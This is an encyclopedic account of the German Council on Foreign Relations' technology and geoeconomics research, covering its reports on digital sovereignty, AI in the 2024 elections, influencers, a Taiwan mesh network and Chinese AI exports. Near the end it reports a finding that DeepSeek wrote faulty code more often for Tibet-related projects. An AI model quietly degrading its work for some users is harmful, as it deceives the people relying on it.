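# DGAP's Center for Geopolitics, Geoeconomics, and Technology

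## DGAP and its first technology programme, 2020 to 2022

The German Council on Foreign Relations (Deutsche Gesellschaft für Auswärtige Politik, DGAP) is a foreign-policy think tank and membership organisation in Berlin. Its Center for Geopolitics, Geoeconomics, and Technology studies artificial intelligence, semiconductors, cybersecurity and trade, and how rivalry between the United States and China in these fields affects Europe. The center grew out of two older programmes, one on geoeconomics and one on technology. DGAP launched the technology programme in October 2020.

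DGAP was founded in Bonn in 1955. According to *The German Council on Foreign Relations Will Be Led by a Co-Leadership* (diplo.news, 2026), its founders modelled it on the Council on Foreign Relations in New York and Chatham House in London, and wanted a forum where politicians, entrepreneurs, media people and diplomats could talk. It still combines a registered association of fee-paying members with a research institute whose staff advise ministries and parliament. Federal grants and company donations supplement the fees.

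The institute publishes in four formats, which DGAP lists in rising order of detail as memo, policy brief, analysis and report. All are free to read. In 2021 and 2022, for example, its researchers published a memo on internet governance, a policy brief on Japan's economic security measures, an analysis of cooperation between the EU and the United States on technology rules, and a 92-page report on German digital policy as a whole. DGAP also publishes the magazine *Internationale Politik*, which devoted a special issue to digital sovereignty, according to *The battle for digital sovereignty*, an article on german-foreign-policy.com. DGAP labels work that its experts write for other organisations an "external publication".

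Geoeconomics, a term that recurs throughout this work, is the use of trade, technology, finance and energy policy to reach strategic goals. For instance, after the 2022 invasion of Ukraine, the United States and the EU cut off Russia's supply of high-end chips to weaken its production of drones and guided missiles. *A German Digital Grand Strategy* (Barker and Hagebölling 2022), the technology programme's largest report, discusses this case.

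Economic security means protecting an economy against supply cut-offs, coercion and the loss of critical technology. The 2016 takeover of the robot maker Kuka alarmed the German government and led it to tighten its investment rules. By 2022, the authorities required notice of any foreign purchase of more than 20 percent of the votes in a company in fields such as AI, robotics or chips.

Digital sovereignty is the ability of a state or the EU to make its own choices about digital technology without being constrained by foreign suppliers. According to Internationale Politik Quarterly, the English-language edition of DGAP's magazine, American firms lead almost the whole European cloud market, and a US law, the CLOUD Act, gives American authorities extensive access to data that these firms hold outside the United States. A German ministry that stores its files with one of these firms therefore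 cannot decide alone who may read them.

### The launch and the first report

The technology programme began on 5 October 2020 under Tyson Barker. In the announcement by DGAP (2020), Daniela Schwarzer, then DGAP's director, said it was starting the programme because technology would largely determine the course of international developments and German and European policymakers increasingly needed advice on it. Barker had worked in transatlantic politics as deputy executive director of Aspen Germany, a senior adviser in the European bureau of the US State Department, and director for transatlantic relations at the Bertelsmann Foundation. In keeping with that background, he went on to treat technology largely as a question of alliances.

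DGAP set the programme four questions:

- How can Europe achieve digital sovereignty?
- How does the fusion of civilian and military technology change conflict?
- How can Germany and Europe lead in shaping norms for cyberspace and the governance of the internet?
- How should Germany deal with digital democracy and disinformation, including the integrity of elections?

The programme description had no separate question on AI. It listed AI among several "general purpose technologies", along with cloud computing, the industrial internet, robotics, quantum computing and virtual reality. It also placed Europe between "surveillance capitalism" and "techno-authoritarianism", roughly the American company model and the Chinese state model. This view of Europe as under pressure from both sides is in tension with the argument Barker made in 2022.

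The programme's first large study, *Europe's Capacity to Act in the Global Tech Race* (Sahin and Barker 2021), appeared in April 2021. Toomas Ilves, the former president of Estonia, and Portugal's secretary of state for the digital transition opened DGAP's launch event. Kaan Sahin had been a research fellow at DGAP until March and had then joined the policy planning staff of the German Foreign Office. DGAP announced him as a speaker from the ministry, which he had recently been advising from outside.

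Sahin and Barker used a qualitative assessment and a survey of experts to study AI, cloud computing, 5G and mobile networks, semiconductors and quantum computing. Their main finding was that the EU had fallen behind and risked a world in which other countries would have to choose between an American and a Chinese technology sphere. Barker and Hagebölling later reprinted the ratings. In AI, 60.4 percent of the experts saw the United States in the lead in 2021, 31.3 percent China and 3.7 percent the EU. For 2030, 55 percent expected China to lead, 37 percent the United States and 6.8 percent the EU. In cloud computing 95 percent named the United States as the leader, and in 5G a large majority named China. These ratings are opinions, and the 2030 forecast in particular reflects the mood of 2021 more than any country's technical capabilities.

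The respondents blamed Europe's position on its late start and on the lack of a European Google or Amazon. They ranked access to the EU market first among the advantages Europe could use, followed by regulatory power, standard-setting and control of data. On strategy, 54 percent wanted the EU to chart its own path between Washington and Beijing, while 46 percent wanted it to move closer to the United States. Barker followed this up in November 2021 with a DGAP monitoring study, *The Digital Technology Environment and Europe's Capacity to Act*, which traced EU digital policy from the definition of a problem to the effect of the resulting law and urged the EU to separate the essential from the merely "nice to have".

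### A German Digital Grand Strategy

Barker wrote the November 2022 report with David Hagebölling, an associate fellow (an outside expert under contract to DGAP) who also worked at the Hasso Plattner Institute. They drew on seven off-the-record workshops between July and October 2021 with a working group of 38 people: elected politicians and officials, party staff who worked on the coalition agreement, company managers, academics and digital-rights advocates. The Open Society Initiative for Europe paid for the project. The report presents the considered opinion of people close to German policy, backed by published statistics. It makes 48 recommendations but gives costs for only a few and does not rank them.

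The diagnosis starts from the Digital Strategy that the German cabinet had adopted in August 2022. Barker and Hagebölling call it a good first step and then complain that its 52 pages mention China once and that it came without a budget. German digital policy, as they see it, had kept to "four B's": *Bund-Land* (relations between the federation and the states), *Bürokratie* (digital administration), *Breitband* (broadband) and *Bildung* (education). All four were necessary, but none prepared the country for pressure from abroad, and proceeding step by step had let four gaps open up:

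- Data: European data markets remained shallow, and companies were reluctant to share what they had.
- Adoption: Germany ranked 20th of 27 EU states in the use of cloud services.
- Investment and commercialisation: Europe drew 12 percent of the world's private funding for AI, against 40 percent for the United States and 32 percent for Asia, although its basic research was on a par with theirs.
- Cyber: attacks on companies, hospitals and local government had intensified since the pandemic.

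The report then distinguishes two views of what digital sovereignty should mean, one "rules-centric" and the other "player-centric". The rules-centric view comes from the German ordoliberal tradition, in which the state sets firm rules for competition and otherwise leaves markets open. The player-centric view, which the report attributes to France and parts of the European Commission, relies on building up European suppliers, protecting them and keeping data inside Europe. The report argues that the EU had obscured this difference for the sake of consensus, and that Germany should now openly favour rules and the "freedom to choose".

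They also reject the "third way" between the United States and China that a slim majority had favoured in the 2021 survey. If Europe cites sovereignty to justify localising data and services, they argue, Russia and China can do the same to justify their own controls. Europe also depends on American digital services and East Asian hardware, so a world of closed regional spheres would hurt it more than most. They conclude that Germany should stand with like-minded states, above all the United States, and build "stabilizers" into its industry against shocks from the US-China rivalry.

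Whether this is right depends on how reliable the United States is as a partner, and the report includes some evidence against its own position. It notes that Washington forced vaccine makers to serve American contracts first during the pandemic, and that new US chip controls in October 2022 strained European companies deeply integrated into the same supply chains. Barker (2022), writing in German for *Internationale Politik*, described the United States as a once fairly benevolent hegemon whose measures against Chinese technology firms under President Trump had often caused collateral damage in Europe. The report offers its "stabilizers" as the answer to this problem, but does not specify how much dependence on an ally is too much.

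Barker and Hagebölling's main worry about AI was that German carmakers, machine builders and medical-technology firms would be too slow to put algorithms into their products. Only 6 percent of mid-sized companies had an AI strategy. The federal government was slow as well. By mid-2021 it had paid out €250 million of the €5 billion it had promised for AI up to 2025, although it did fill 100 new professorships. More than 70 universities and colleges, including important centers of AI research, had "civil clauses" that restricted research to non-military purposes, which Barker and Hagebölling considered outdated for a technology with so many uses. They also cited an estimate that AI could add 11.3 percent, or €430 billion, to German output by 2030, but it comes from the consultancy PwC and deserves little weight.

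One table in the report compares present and medium-term technologies. It lists "narrow AI" under the first and AI "on track to artificial general intelligence" under the second, but the report bases no recommendation on the difference. Compute, the chips and data centers needed to train and run AI models, appears mostly as something that research institutes must offer to keep good staff. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of the same month. The report barely discusses who owns the largest models or who can afford to train them.

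The paper reported that Europe's share of world chip manufacturing capacity had fallen from 44 percent in 1990 to 8 percent, that more than three quarters of production took place in Asia, and that the Taiwanese company TSMC made roughly 90 percent of the most advanced chips. This is a strategic dependency, meaning reliance on a foreign supplier that is hard to replace and that someone could use to apply pressure. The paper judged that a disruption in East Asia would probably hurt Germany much more than the loss of Russian gas, but advised against trying to bring the whole supply chain home because of the cost. It recommended that Germany buy from a wider range of suppliers and strengthen the areas where others depend on it. For example, three of the five main suppliers to ASML, the Dutch maker of the machines that print advanced chips, were the German companies Zeiss, Trumpf and Jenoptik.

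The same reasoning led Barker and Hagebölling to export controls, though they wrote that controls only gain time, and less of it for software such as AI, which is easier to copy or obtain illicitly than a production process that requires a lot of capital and skill. They wanted Germany to have two instruments on the American model: an "Entity List" of foreign buyers to whom companies may not sell critical technology, and a "Foreign-Direct Product Rule", which extends controls to goods made abroad with domestic technology. They also proposed a new committee of allies to coordinate such measures. The existing Wassenaar Arrangement has 42 members, including Russia, and none of them can veto another's exports. The proposal for purely German instruments looks weaker, since Barker and Hagebölling conceded that most of Europe's critical choke points lie outside Germany. An EU list would have more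 force, but export licensing is largely a national power.

For cloud computing, Barker and Hagebölling put their hopes in Gaia-X, a Franco-German initiative for common standards that would let users move data between providers. Its French and German supporters had fallen out over whether to admit American and Chinese companies. Germany had also joined France, Italy and Spain in backing "sovereignty requirements" for the EU's cloud certificate. The strictest level could shut out Amazon, Microsoft and Google and harm European firms with American business, such as SAP and Deutsche Telekom. Barker and Hagebölling disliked that prospect and recommended opening Gaia-X to the United States and other partners. But by their own account it had low adoption, uncertain demand and fading political support in Berlin, which made it an odd project to internationalise.

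Much of the remaining advice concerns government institutions and procedures. The Foreign Office should appoint a technology ambassador with the rank of state secretary, the Bundestag should form a working group across its committees, and ministries should assess the effects of digital laws outside Europe before passing them on to Brussels. The advice also includes extending Germany's checks on the trustworthiness of suppliers from 5G equipment to smart cities, power grids and satellites. Huawei was then on course to provide up to 60 percent of the country's 5G network.

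### New technology in the German military

DGAP also released the last chapter separately, as *Ethical and Operational*, on 9 November 2022. It takes up the programme's question about civilian and military technology. In February 2022 Chancellor Olaf Scholz had announced a *Zeitenwende*, a turning point in defence policy, with a €100 billion special fund for the armed forces, the Bundeswehr. Hagebölling and Barker ask what the money would do for AI, satellite links, quantum communication and advanced mobile networks, and fear it will do little.

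They start from the premise that armies must now adapt AI developed by companies, whereas in the twentieth century armies developed nuclear power and the internet and civilians found uses for them afterwards. German policy had not caught up with this change. The defence White Paper of 2016 mentions AI once in 143 pages, and the national strategies for AI and 5G hardly mention defence. Of the €100 billion, the government had set aside €422 million directly for research on the new technologies, all of it for AI. They wanted this raised to at least 2 percent, or €2 billion, and a fund with guaranteed minimum budgets through 2030, because research takes years and annual spending fluctuates.

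The other half of their case is about ethics. Germany took almost a decade to decide to arm its Heron drones, and Barker and Hagebölling blame a debate that often confused unmanned aircraft, which a person steers remotely, with autonomous ones, which can act with some independence. They still want the ethical questions discussed, and suggest workshops in which politicians and citizens play through likely scenarios, such as a drone swarm attack that leaves no time for a human to choose each target, and then discuss how much machine autonomy they would accept. The suggestion is sensible, but the chapter shows only that the drone decision was slow. It offers no case in which ethical scruples kept a useful AI system from the troops, and its figures point at least as much to money and to ministries that plan separately.

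### What became of the advice

Barker and Hagebölling had addressed many of their proposals to Germany's first National Security Strategy, then in preparation. The chancellery and the finance ministry delayed the strategy in early 2023, according to an article on DGAP's website. On 18 November 2025, at the Summit on European Digital Sovereignty in Berlin, France and Germany presented initiatives on data protection, cloud markets and advanced AI, together with €12 billion in promised private investment. The 2022 report had recommended more capital for digital technology and a stronger European cloud, but so many others had asked for both that the initiatives cannot be credited to the report in particular.

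The summit also revived the dispute over what sovereignty means. Anke Hassel and Frieder Kitsch, in the Jacques Delors Centre's *European Tech Sovereignty Requires Digital Leverage, Not Self-Sufficiency* (2025), object that the summit treated sovereignty as a matter of how much infrastructure Europe can build rather than who controls digital markets. Their view is close to the rules-centric position of 2022, and their criticism suggests that Berlin had moved some way towards the French position.

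Barker had left the programme long before then. He returned to the US State Department in 2023 and rose to deputy special representative for Ukraine's economic recovery, according to Aspen Institute Romania's *Tyson Barker*.

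## The merger into one center and its work on cyber and the information space

DGAP merged its technology and geoeconomics programmes into the center in the first months of 2023. It does not seem to have announced the merger, so job titles are the best evidence for the date. DGAP's publication list *Publikationen Dr. Claudia Schmucker* (2023), dated 23 January, still describes Schmucker, a trade policy specialist, as head of the geoeconomics programme. The title page of Katja Muñoz's *Mobilizing Social Media Influencers* (2023), which DGAP published on 17 May, lists her as a research fellow in the new center.

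Two profiles of Schmucker suggest an earlier date. The English one, which DGAP last updated in January 2023, already calls her head of the center. The German one, on the website of Internationale Politik Quarterly, lists her as its head since autumn 2020. The merged center cannot be that old, because Barker still headed a separate technology programme in November 2022. The German profile probably counts the geoeconomics programme as an earlier form of the center. As for the English profile, the change may have come in the last week of January, or someone may have edited her title later without updating the date.

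Guntram Wolff, an economist who formerly ran the Brussels think tank Bruegel, led DGAP from August 2022 to February 2024. The merger therefore took place while he was in charge, and it fit his own work on geoeconomics. In November 2022, he and Schmucker published a policy brief on managing risks in economic relations with China. But DGAP did not mention the merger in its statement announcing his departure, and nothing else ties him to it directly. Barker's return to the State Department in 2023 may have mattered as much.

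DGAP gave no reasons either. The closest thing to an argument for the merger is *Freie Digitale* (2023), an essay in a special issue of *Internationale Politik* by Hagebölling, who co-wrote the 2022 report. He complained that Germany still treated innovation, industrial policy, regulation, cybersecurity and defence as separate subjects, and wanted ministries to think about technology, the economy and security together. He was writing about the federal government, but the same reasoning supports a research center that covers all three. He also warned that too much state direction could feed the worldwide technology mercantilism that hurts German exporters, and said politicians should always ask how much a gain in security is worth to them.

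### Dependencies and leverage

The center's mission statement, DGAP's *Center for Geopolitics, Geoeconomics, and Technology*, starts from the rivalry between the United States and China and from Russia's war against Ukraine. It lists five main topics:

- how Germany and Europe must position themselves in technology to stay competitive with China and the United States
- how they can expand their sovereignty in cybersecurity, the information space and digital strategy
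- how they can control their dependencies and build leverage over others
- which trade policy would keep Europe a global player
- how relations with large emerging economies such as India and Brazil will develop as the world fragments

The center applies this research in three fields. The first is Europe's capacity to act, which includes cybersecurity, trade policy and reducing strategic dependencies on China, for example in case of an escalation over Taiwan. The center also develops scenarios for reconstruction and for Europe's energy transition after the Russian invasion, and studies how Europe can stay competitive as it moves to a green economy while other countries subsidise theirs.

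Technology used to have its own programme but now shares the center with trade, finance and energy. Of the four questions DGAP set in 2020, digital sovereignty remains largely intact. Elections and disinformation are now covered only by the phrase "information space", and the fusion of civilian and military technology is no longer listed. The mission statement does not mention AI. Leverage is the more significant addition. Barker and Hagebölling had already recommended that Germany strengthen the areas where others depend on it, and the center made this a standing research question.

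The statement gives no criteria for telling a dangerous dependency from a harmless one. It names only China in connection with strategic dependencies, although American firms dominate the European cloud market. The center's projects follow the statement only loosely. Much of its technology work in 2023 and 2024 dealt with elections and social media, topics that came more from the old programme than from geoeconomics.

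### AI in the elections of 2024

In a memo on AI in electoral politics, DGAP (2023) argued that political legitimacy now depended on trust in new technologies, and that European policymakers had to maintain this trust ahead of the many elections due in 2024. DGAP's *AI/Democracy Initiative* followed, aiming to monitor the use of AI in those elections and recommend good practice before the German federal election of 2025. DGAP covered Germany, France and the United States. Its partner, the Friedrich Naumann Foundation, which is close to Germany's liberal party, the FDP, covered India, Mexico and South Africa. DGAP's *KI/Demokratie-Initiative* listed Ghana among the planned countries, but the final list does not include it.

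The researchers used the same method everywhere. They searched Cision, a media-monitoring tool, for news articles about AI, social media platforms and the main parties and candidates. From these articles they picked out specific incidents by hand, counting each incident once no matter how many newspapers reported it. Then they sorted the incidents by type of threat. Five categories came from a report by the EU's diplomatic service: threats to information consumption, to citizens' ability to vote, to candidates and parties, to trust in democracy, and to election infrastructure. The researchers added a sixth for uses of AI that had political implications but did not fit the other five.

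DGAP acknowledges that this produces a selection bias, because anything on social media that newspapers didn't report is missing, but says the reported incidents are arguably the ones that mattered most. That is doubtful for Germany, where 65 percent of people use WhatsApp and nobody outside a private chat can see what circulates in it. Comparisons between countries are even less reliable, because the count may partly measure how much the press writes about AI. The United States had the most articles and the most incidents, and South Africa had the fewest of both.

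For the German country study, Muñoz and Laumann, in *KI und Wahlen*, collected 4,140 articles from 1 January to 23 September 2024. This period covers the European election and the state elections in Saxony, Thuringia and Brandenburg. They found 37 incidents:

| Type of threat | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Candidates and parties | 14 |
| Secondary political influence | 12 |
| Information consumption | 11 |
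| Ability to vote | 0 |
| Trust in democracy | 0 |
| Election infrastructure | 0 |

Many of these were harmless, like a deepfake of Chancellor Scholz as a bodybuilder. According to the study, the use of AI in Germany was still very experimental.

The far-right AfD used AI images regularly and seldom labelled them, and its Brandenburg branch released an election video made entirely with AI that showed threatening visions of the future. The established parties used AI images sparingly and usually labelled them. The newly founded Sahra Wagenknecht Alliance (BSW), which was short of staff, used ChatGPT to check and sort texts and to argue issues from different sides. It also used an AI voice to sing the party's name over dance beats. In Saxony, the AfD and the FDP offered chatbots that answered questions about their manifestos.

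Muñoz and Laumann conclude from this that the success of the AfD's combination of AI content, targeted advertising and skilful use of platform algorithms was reflected in its 15.9 percent at the European election. Their evidence doesn't support this conclusion, because a count of press reports can't show why people voted as they did, and the study does not weigh the AfD's online campaign against migration, the economy or the unpopularity of the government. The study also counts social media recommendation algorithms as AI. Much of the evidence on the AfD concerns its reach on TikTok, which a party can achieve with ordinary video clips. According to research that the study cites, the AfD reached twice as many potential first-time voters there as all other parties together.

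The partner organisation, the Friedrich Naumann Foundation, read the project's results more cautiously. Its *AI in the super election year* concludes that AI did not directly influence the outcome of the elections examined and aggravates old problems more than it creates new ones. This fits the evidence better, though the foundation had no measure of voters' decisions either. The paper's cases show other kinds of harm. In India, a deepfake of the Bollywood star Ranveer Singh criticising Prime Minister Modi went viral without a label. The paper also documents fake nude images of two women candidates in Mexico. Another Mexican case involves an audio recording in which a mayor, Paola Angón, seemed to talk about paying to be considered for re-election. She dismissed it as a deepfake, but detection tools rated it 95 percent authentic. Researchers use the term "liar's dividend" for politicians'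 ability to deny genuine recordings once everyone knows that convincing fakes exist. A search for AI-generated content will tend to miss such cases because the content is real.

Muñoz and Laumann point to a gap in the EU's AI Act, which puts stricter duties on companies that provide AI systems than on those who use them. A party that makes its posters with another company's image generator counts as a user. The act requires labels on AI-generated content, but its exceptions for satire and creative work leave room for evasion, and Muñoz and Laumann concede that a label does little to weaken the effect of an emotional image. The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, the foundation close to the Christian Democrats that published the study, highlights several of its recommendations, including a binding code of conduct for parties and strict enforcement of existing rules for platforms. The code looks more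 useful, because it could cover how parties use AI as well as whether they label it.

### Influencers, human and artificial

Muñoz's main subject at the center has been influencers. Her 2023 brief treats them as potential allies against disinformation. The EU's Digital Services Act rests on the view that platforms cannot adequately police themselves, and it requires each member state to appoint a coordinator to oversee them. Muñoz proposed that these coordinators work with platform councils drawn from civil society that would include influencer associations.

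Muñoz's *Influencers and Their Ability to Engineer Collective Online Behavior*, published on the day of the 2024 US presidential election, has a darker tone than the earlier work. Influencers can spread important information, but they can also steer trends and mobilise their communities in concert, and the brief warns that this could lead to large-scale violence in the wrong hands. It cites posts that together drew nearly 400 million impressions, but impressions count how often a post appeared on a screen and are weak evidence that it changed anyone's mind.

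Muñoz's *Disinformation and the Role of Social Media Influencers* (2025) goes further and describes traditional campaign infrastructure in the 2024 US election as "largely supplanted" by platforms and influencers. In her study of Germany, she had observed that parties were using doorstep canvassing and rallies as much as before, or more. The two countries may differ, but the contrast is a reason to treat the American claim with care. In an interview with BMZ Digital, she called for independent early-warning systems to detect manipulation campaigns faster, and complained that many platforms still refuse to provide the data access that the Digital Services Act requires. Data access is probably her most practical demand, since without it researchers have to fall back on newspaper searches and impression counts.

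*The Influence Evolution* (Muñoz and Pericàs Riera, 2025) brought AI into this line of work. It sorts online personas by how far a human controls them and how open they are about it. Human influencers, at one end, use AI to edit videos or translate captions. AI avatars are digital figures openly run by people, while AI influencers are synthetic characters whose operators may stay hidden. AI agents, at the other end, would create content, answer followers and negotiate sponsorships with minimal human oversight. According to the brief, no fully autonomous influencer existed in May 2025.

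The scheme is useful for regulation because a duty to disclose who controls an account matters most when the operator is hidden. But the brief applies it inconsistently. Its main example of an avatar is Aitana López, a fictional fitness enthusiast from Barcelona created by a Spanish agency, who reportedly earns up to €10,000 a month. The agency presents her as if she were real, which makes her an AI influencer by the brief's definitions.

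The second half of the brief is a scenario in which autonomous AI influencers become mainstream by the beginning of 2026. It comes from DGAP's German-American Initiative on Influencers, Disinformation, and Democracy in the Digital Age, whose participants met in Berlin from 8 to 12 April 2025. They assumed that AI agents were coming soon and worked out what would follow. In the scenario, followers grow attached to machines, platform owners gain power through their own AI systems, and users sort themselves by how much AI they will tolerate. Muñoz and Pericàs Riera present this as an aid to strategic thinking and not as a forecast, which is fair, since the participants did not assess how likely mass deployment was.

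The brief recommends clear labels that name the organisation behind an AI persona, consent rules for systems that track users' emotional responses, and EU funding for decentralised networks, in which many independent servers exchange posts and no single company controls the network. Its case for decentralisation is weak. It cites the growth of Threads, which has more than 350 million monthly users, as a sign that such networks are becoming mainstream, but Threads belongs to Meta. By the brief's own account, moderation also becomes harder when every community sets its own rules. DGAP has since renamed the initiative. A project list from 2026 calls it the German-American Initiative on Influencers and Leadership in the Digital Age, without "disinformation" or "democracy" in the title.

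### Norms in cyberspace and a mesh network for Taiwan

The center also inherited from 2020 the question of who makes the rules for the internet. DGAP lists a project called Norms in Cyberspace under the center, but the list gives only its name. DGAP has also belonged to the Global Forum on Cyber Expertise (GFCE), a network for building cyber capacity, since 25 October 2022, according to GFCE's *DGAP (German Council on Foreign Relations)*. Hagebölling's essay explains that non-governmental bodies handle most of the internet's administration by technical criteria, and that China and Russia have worked for years to give intergovernmental organisations a larger role. In 2022 the EU, the United States and dozens of other states signed a declaration that based the future of the internet on democratic principles. Within months China had turned its World Internet Conference in Wuzhen into an international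 organisation that promotes a rival idea, cyber sovereignty. Hagebölling wanted Germany to respond by strengthening coordination in the G7 and the EU-US Trade and Technology Council, and by bringing in more partners.

More recent work on cyberspace deals with physical resilience and extends the center's concern with dependency to war. Valentin Weber, a senior associate fellow at DGAP, wrote *Taiwan's Resilience in the Face of China's Cyber Challenge* (Weber 2026) while he was a visiting fellow at the Institute for National Defense and Security Research in Taiwan. The paper, funded by Taiwan's foreign ministry, examines how the government could still reach its citizens if China attacked. Taiwan has 24 subsea cables, but ships can easily cut them and few vessels can repair them. Missiles could hit the exchange points that link domestic networks. Satellites help, but they cannot serve millions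 of city dwellers at once, and they depend on foreign companies with their own business and political calculations.

Weber proposes a national mesh network, which he calls a measure of last resort and the first of its kind in the world. Small radio devices in such a network pass messages directly to one another, so there is no central server to destroy. Protesters in Hong Kong have used mesh networks. Hundreds of thousands of handheld devices would connect the cities of the west coast from Keelung to Kaohsiung, and longer-range devices would be placed on roofs in the east. The network would carry only text. To avoid congestion, 80 to 90 percent of the devices would only receive messages, and the rest would relay them. Weber and Myf Ma, a human rights researcher who advised on the technology, made the same case in the Taipei Times on 20 March 2026.

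The proposal briefly addresses the obvious objections. An enemy could jam the signals, but the devices can hop between frequencies. It could also use the network to spread false messages, but cryptographic signatures would show who sent them. Because many of the current manufacturers are Chinese, the proposal recommends that Taiwan build its own devices, which need little more than two chips, an antenna and a battery. It includes no cost estimate and no trial close to the planned size.

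Taiwan already has a small volunteer network using Meshtastic, the system that Weber discusses. Domino Theory reports just over 1,000 active devices, which by one estimate cover 80 percent of the island, helped by a device in the Taipei 101 skyscraper that serves much of the capital. In dense cities, though, the devices struggle to reach beyond 200 metres. Coverage therefore seems to depend on a few well-placed nodes, which an enemy could find and destroy. Weber's large numbers of devices are meant to solve that problem, but only a trial could settle whether a network of mostly handheld devices would stay connected across several cities. One user quoted by Domino Theory doubts that Taiwan will ever fully depend on the system but welcomes it as an extra option, which is close to Weber's idea of a last resort.

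The paper also compares the cybersecurity of China and Taiwan. Weber argues that China's surveillance weakens its own defences because end-to-end encryption is uncommon there, and back doors that let the Communist Party read messages also let foreign intelligence services in. Taiwan has no such systemic weakness, although Chinese hackers have breached its networks repeatedly. In 2022, during a visit by Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, they put threatening messages on screens in convenience stores, and the shops simply switched the screens off. Weber's argument is plausible for defence, but it doesn't cover how much damage each side could do in a war, when attackers might use access they had kept in reserve.

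Weber thinks Berlin should study Taiwan's legal penalties for its own dealings with Russian and other hostile ships. In 2025 Taiwan detained the Hong Tai 58, a ship that had damaged a cable to the Penghu islands, and a court sentenced one of the eight Chinese nationals on board to three years in prison. Taiwan has also tightened its laws to let the authorities confiscate ships that refuse to leave sensitive areas. Such penalties are the easiest of Weber's proposals for Germany to adopt, since they require laws and a capable coast guard instead of an untried technology.

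## Chinese AI, compute and European dependence: the research of 2025 and 2026

Weber also leads "China's AI Exports", the DGAP project behind most of its recent research on Chinese AI. The German Foreign Office funds the project, according to the Friedrich Naumann Foundation's press release *China Expands Its Global AI Power*. According to DGAP's *China's AI Exports*, the project examines which AI products China exports, how the state helps to spread them and which regions it targets. It also aims to make Germany and Europe more aware of Chinese activities and to help them develop strategies in response. It currently focuses on embodied AI, AI diplomacy and competition.

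The project has produced three studies, all from the second half of 2026, on chips and computers, on chatbot apps and on Chinese models in Europe. Weber was also one of four authors of a study on robots in December 2025. Together they make one argument:

1. China is exporting more chips, computers and AI software.
2. The buyers come to depend on them.
3. Dependence gives Chinese companies, and through them Beijing, leverage over the buyers.
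4. Europe therefore needs other sources of AI, and products of its own on which others depend.

The evidence for the first step is fairly good. It gets thinner after that.

### Chips and computers

DGAP published *Marginalizing Europe*, a policy brief by Weber and his DGAP colleague Michael Laha, on 30 July 2026. It examines how much compute China sells abroad and who buys it, whereas Europeans mostly discuss how to keep advanced chips out of China and how to make more of their own. Weber and Laha searched Chinese customs records from 2021 to 2025 for four groups of goods sent to 17 destinations: the G7, the six largest economies of Southeast Asia, and Brazil, Russia, India and South Africa.

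China's exports of these goods rose from €151 billion in 2021 to €206.5 billion in 2025:

| Goods | Increase, 2021 to 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Memory chips | €23 billion | 36% |
| Processor chips | €22 billion | 50% |
| Computer parts and accessories | €9 billion | about 30% |
| Computers | €2 billion | 11% |

China still imports far more compute than it exports, €340.3 billion worth in 2025, and its deficit shrank by only about 6 percent. Part of the growth comes from higher prices, since the number of units rose less than their value. The brief contains some careless errors. Its summary puts export growth at 43.5 percent, although its totals yield 37 percent, and it places Europe's largest chip cluster in Lower Saxony instead of Saxony.

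A bigger problem is that these customs records don't show how much of the trade is related to AI. The codes cover AI servers and graphics cards, but also keyboards, power supplies and ordinary desktop computers. Weber and Laha acknowledge that they do not know the AI share, but think it probably rose considerably.

Among the 17 countries, Vietnam bought the most in 2025 (€26.4 billion), followed by Malaysia (€12.5 billion), the United States (€6.95 billion) and India (€6.8 billion). India's high rank surprised Weber and Laha because its relations with China have been tense and it has restricted Chinese technology. The other 13 countries each bought less than India, so at least 30 percent of China's exports must have gone to places outside the sample, which omits Hong Kong, South Korea and Taiwan.

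Weber and Laha conclude that Vietnam and Malaysia are probably already in China's technological sphere of influence. But they also explain that Chinese companies avoid American tariffs by sending goods to both countries for minor processing and then on to the United States. Much of this compute therefore never serves a Vietnamese or Malaysian user. The two countries may well depend on this business, but that differs from depending on Chinese machines to run their AI, and customs data cannot distinguish between the two kinds of dependence.

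Weber and Laha say that Germany and other European countries do not depend excessively on Chinese chips. China sold Germany €2.08 billion of compute in 2025 and bought €1.7 billion, more than twice as much as in 2021. China's surplus fell from €1.1 billion to €350 million. Weber and Laha worry about the future, however, because state support made up 8 percent of Chinese companies' revenues in 2024, compared with 4 percent in the European members of the OECD, and carmakers such as BYD are replacing German chips with their own.

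The brief recommends that European chip policy cover exports as well as domestic supply, and that Europe tie Southeast Asia into a European compute network. It also recommends that Europe pick priority regions for its AI exports, such as the Balkans, Eastern Europe and North Africa, and fund projects there soon instead of writing long strategies. The brief doesn't explain what Europe would sell. The European strength it describes most clearly is Infineon's car chips. Selling more of them would help German industry but wouldn't give Malaysia another source of AI servers.

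### Chatbots and Chinese models

In *The Geopolitics of AI App Exports*, Weber (2026) counts how often people downloaded AI chat apps from Google's Play Store between each app's launch and the end of April 2026. The study builds on his earlier concept of a technological sphere of influence, an area in which an outside power has a privileged ability to control technology. The Friedrich Naumann Foundation's Global Innovation Hub in Taiwan published the study on 8 July 2026.

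According to the Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *America Leads, China Is Catching Up, Europe Is Falling Behind*, American apps had 1.35 billion downloads and Chinese apps 205 million. Vibe, the French company Mistral's app, had 1.26 million, and even in France more people downloaded Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI. Chinese apps had 47 percent of downloads in the Philippines, 38 percent in Indonesia and Peru, and 30 percent in Mexico. They led in Russia and Belarus, where ChatGPT and other American services are unavailable or restricted. Dola, a chatbot from TikTok's owner ByteDance, accounted for most of the Chinese downloads. ByteDance advertised it heavily on social media, with more than 400 different ads in Mexico in October 2025 alone.

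Downloads are a poor measure of dependence. They show only that someone once installed an app, so the total can never fall. DeepSeek's 58 million downloads are still counted, although the excitement about it faded soon after early 2025. The count also omits iPhones. Someone with three chatbots on their phone can give one up without much trouble. Downloads are more useful for Weber's other concern, that whoever runs a popular chatbot can influence what people read, because this requires a large audience even if no one in it depends on the app.

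Weber argues that AI changes this kind of control because a model can act on its maker's values in situations that nobody planned for. He cites a finding by the security company CrowdStrike that DeepSeek wrote faulty code more often for projects connected with Tibet. His explanation is that the Communist Party instructs companies to follow its values, and the model then determines where to apply them. The foundation writes more cautiously of "indications". The pattern doesn't prove that anyone ordered the faulty code, since training a model to avoid a political subject might also make it worse at tasks that mention that subject.

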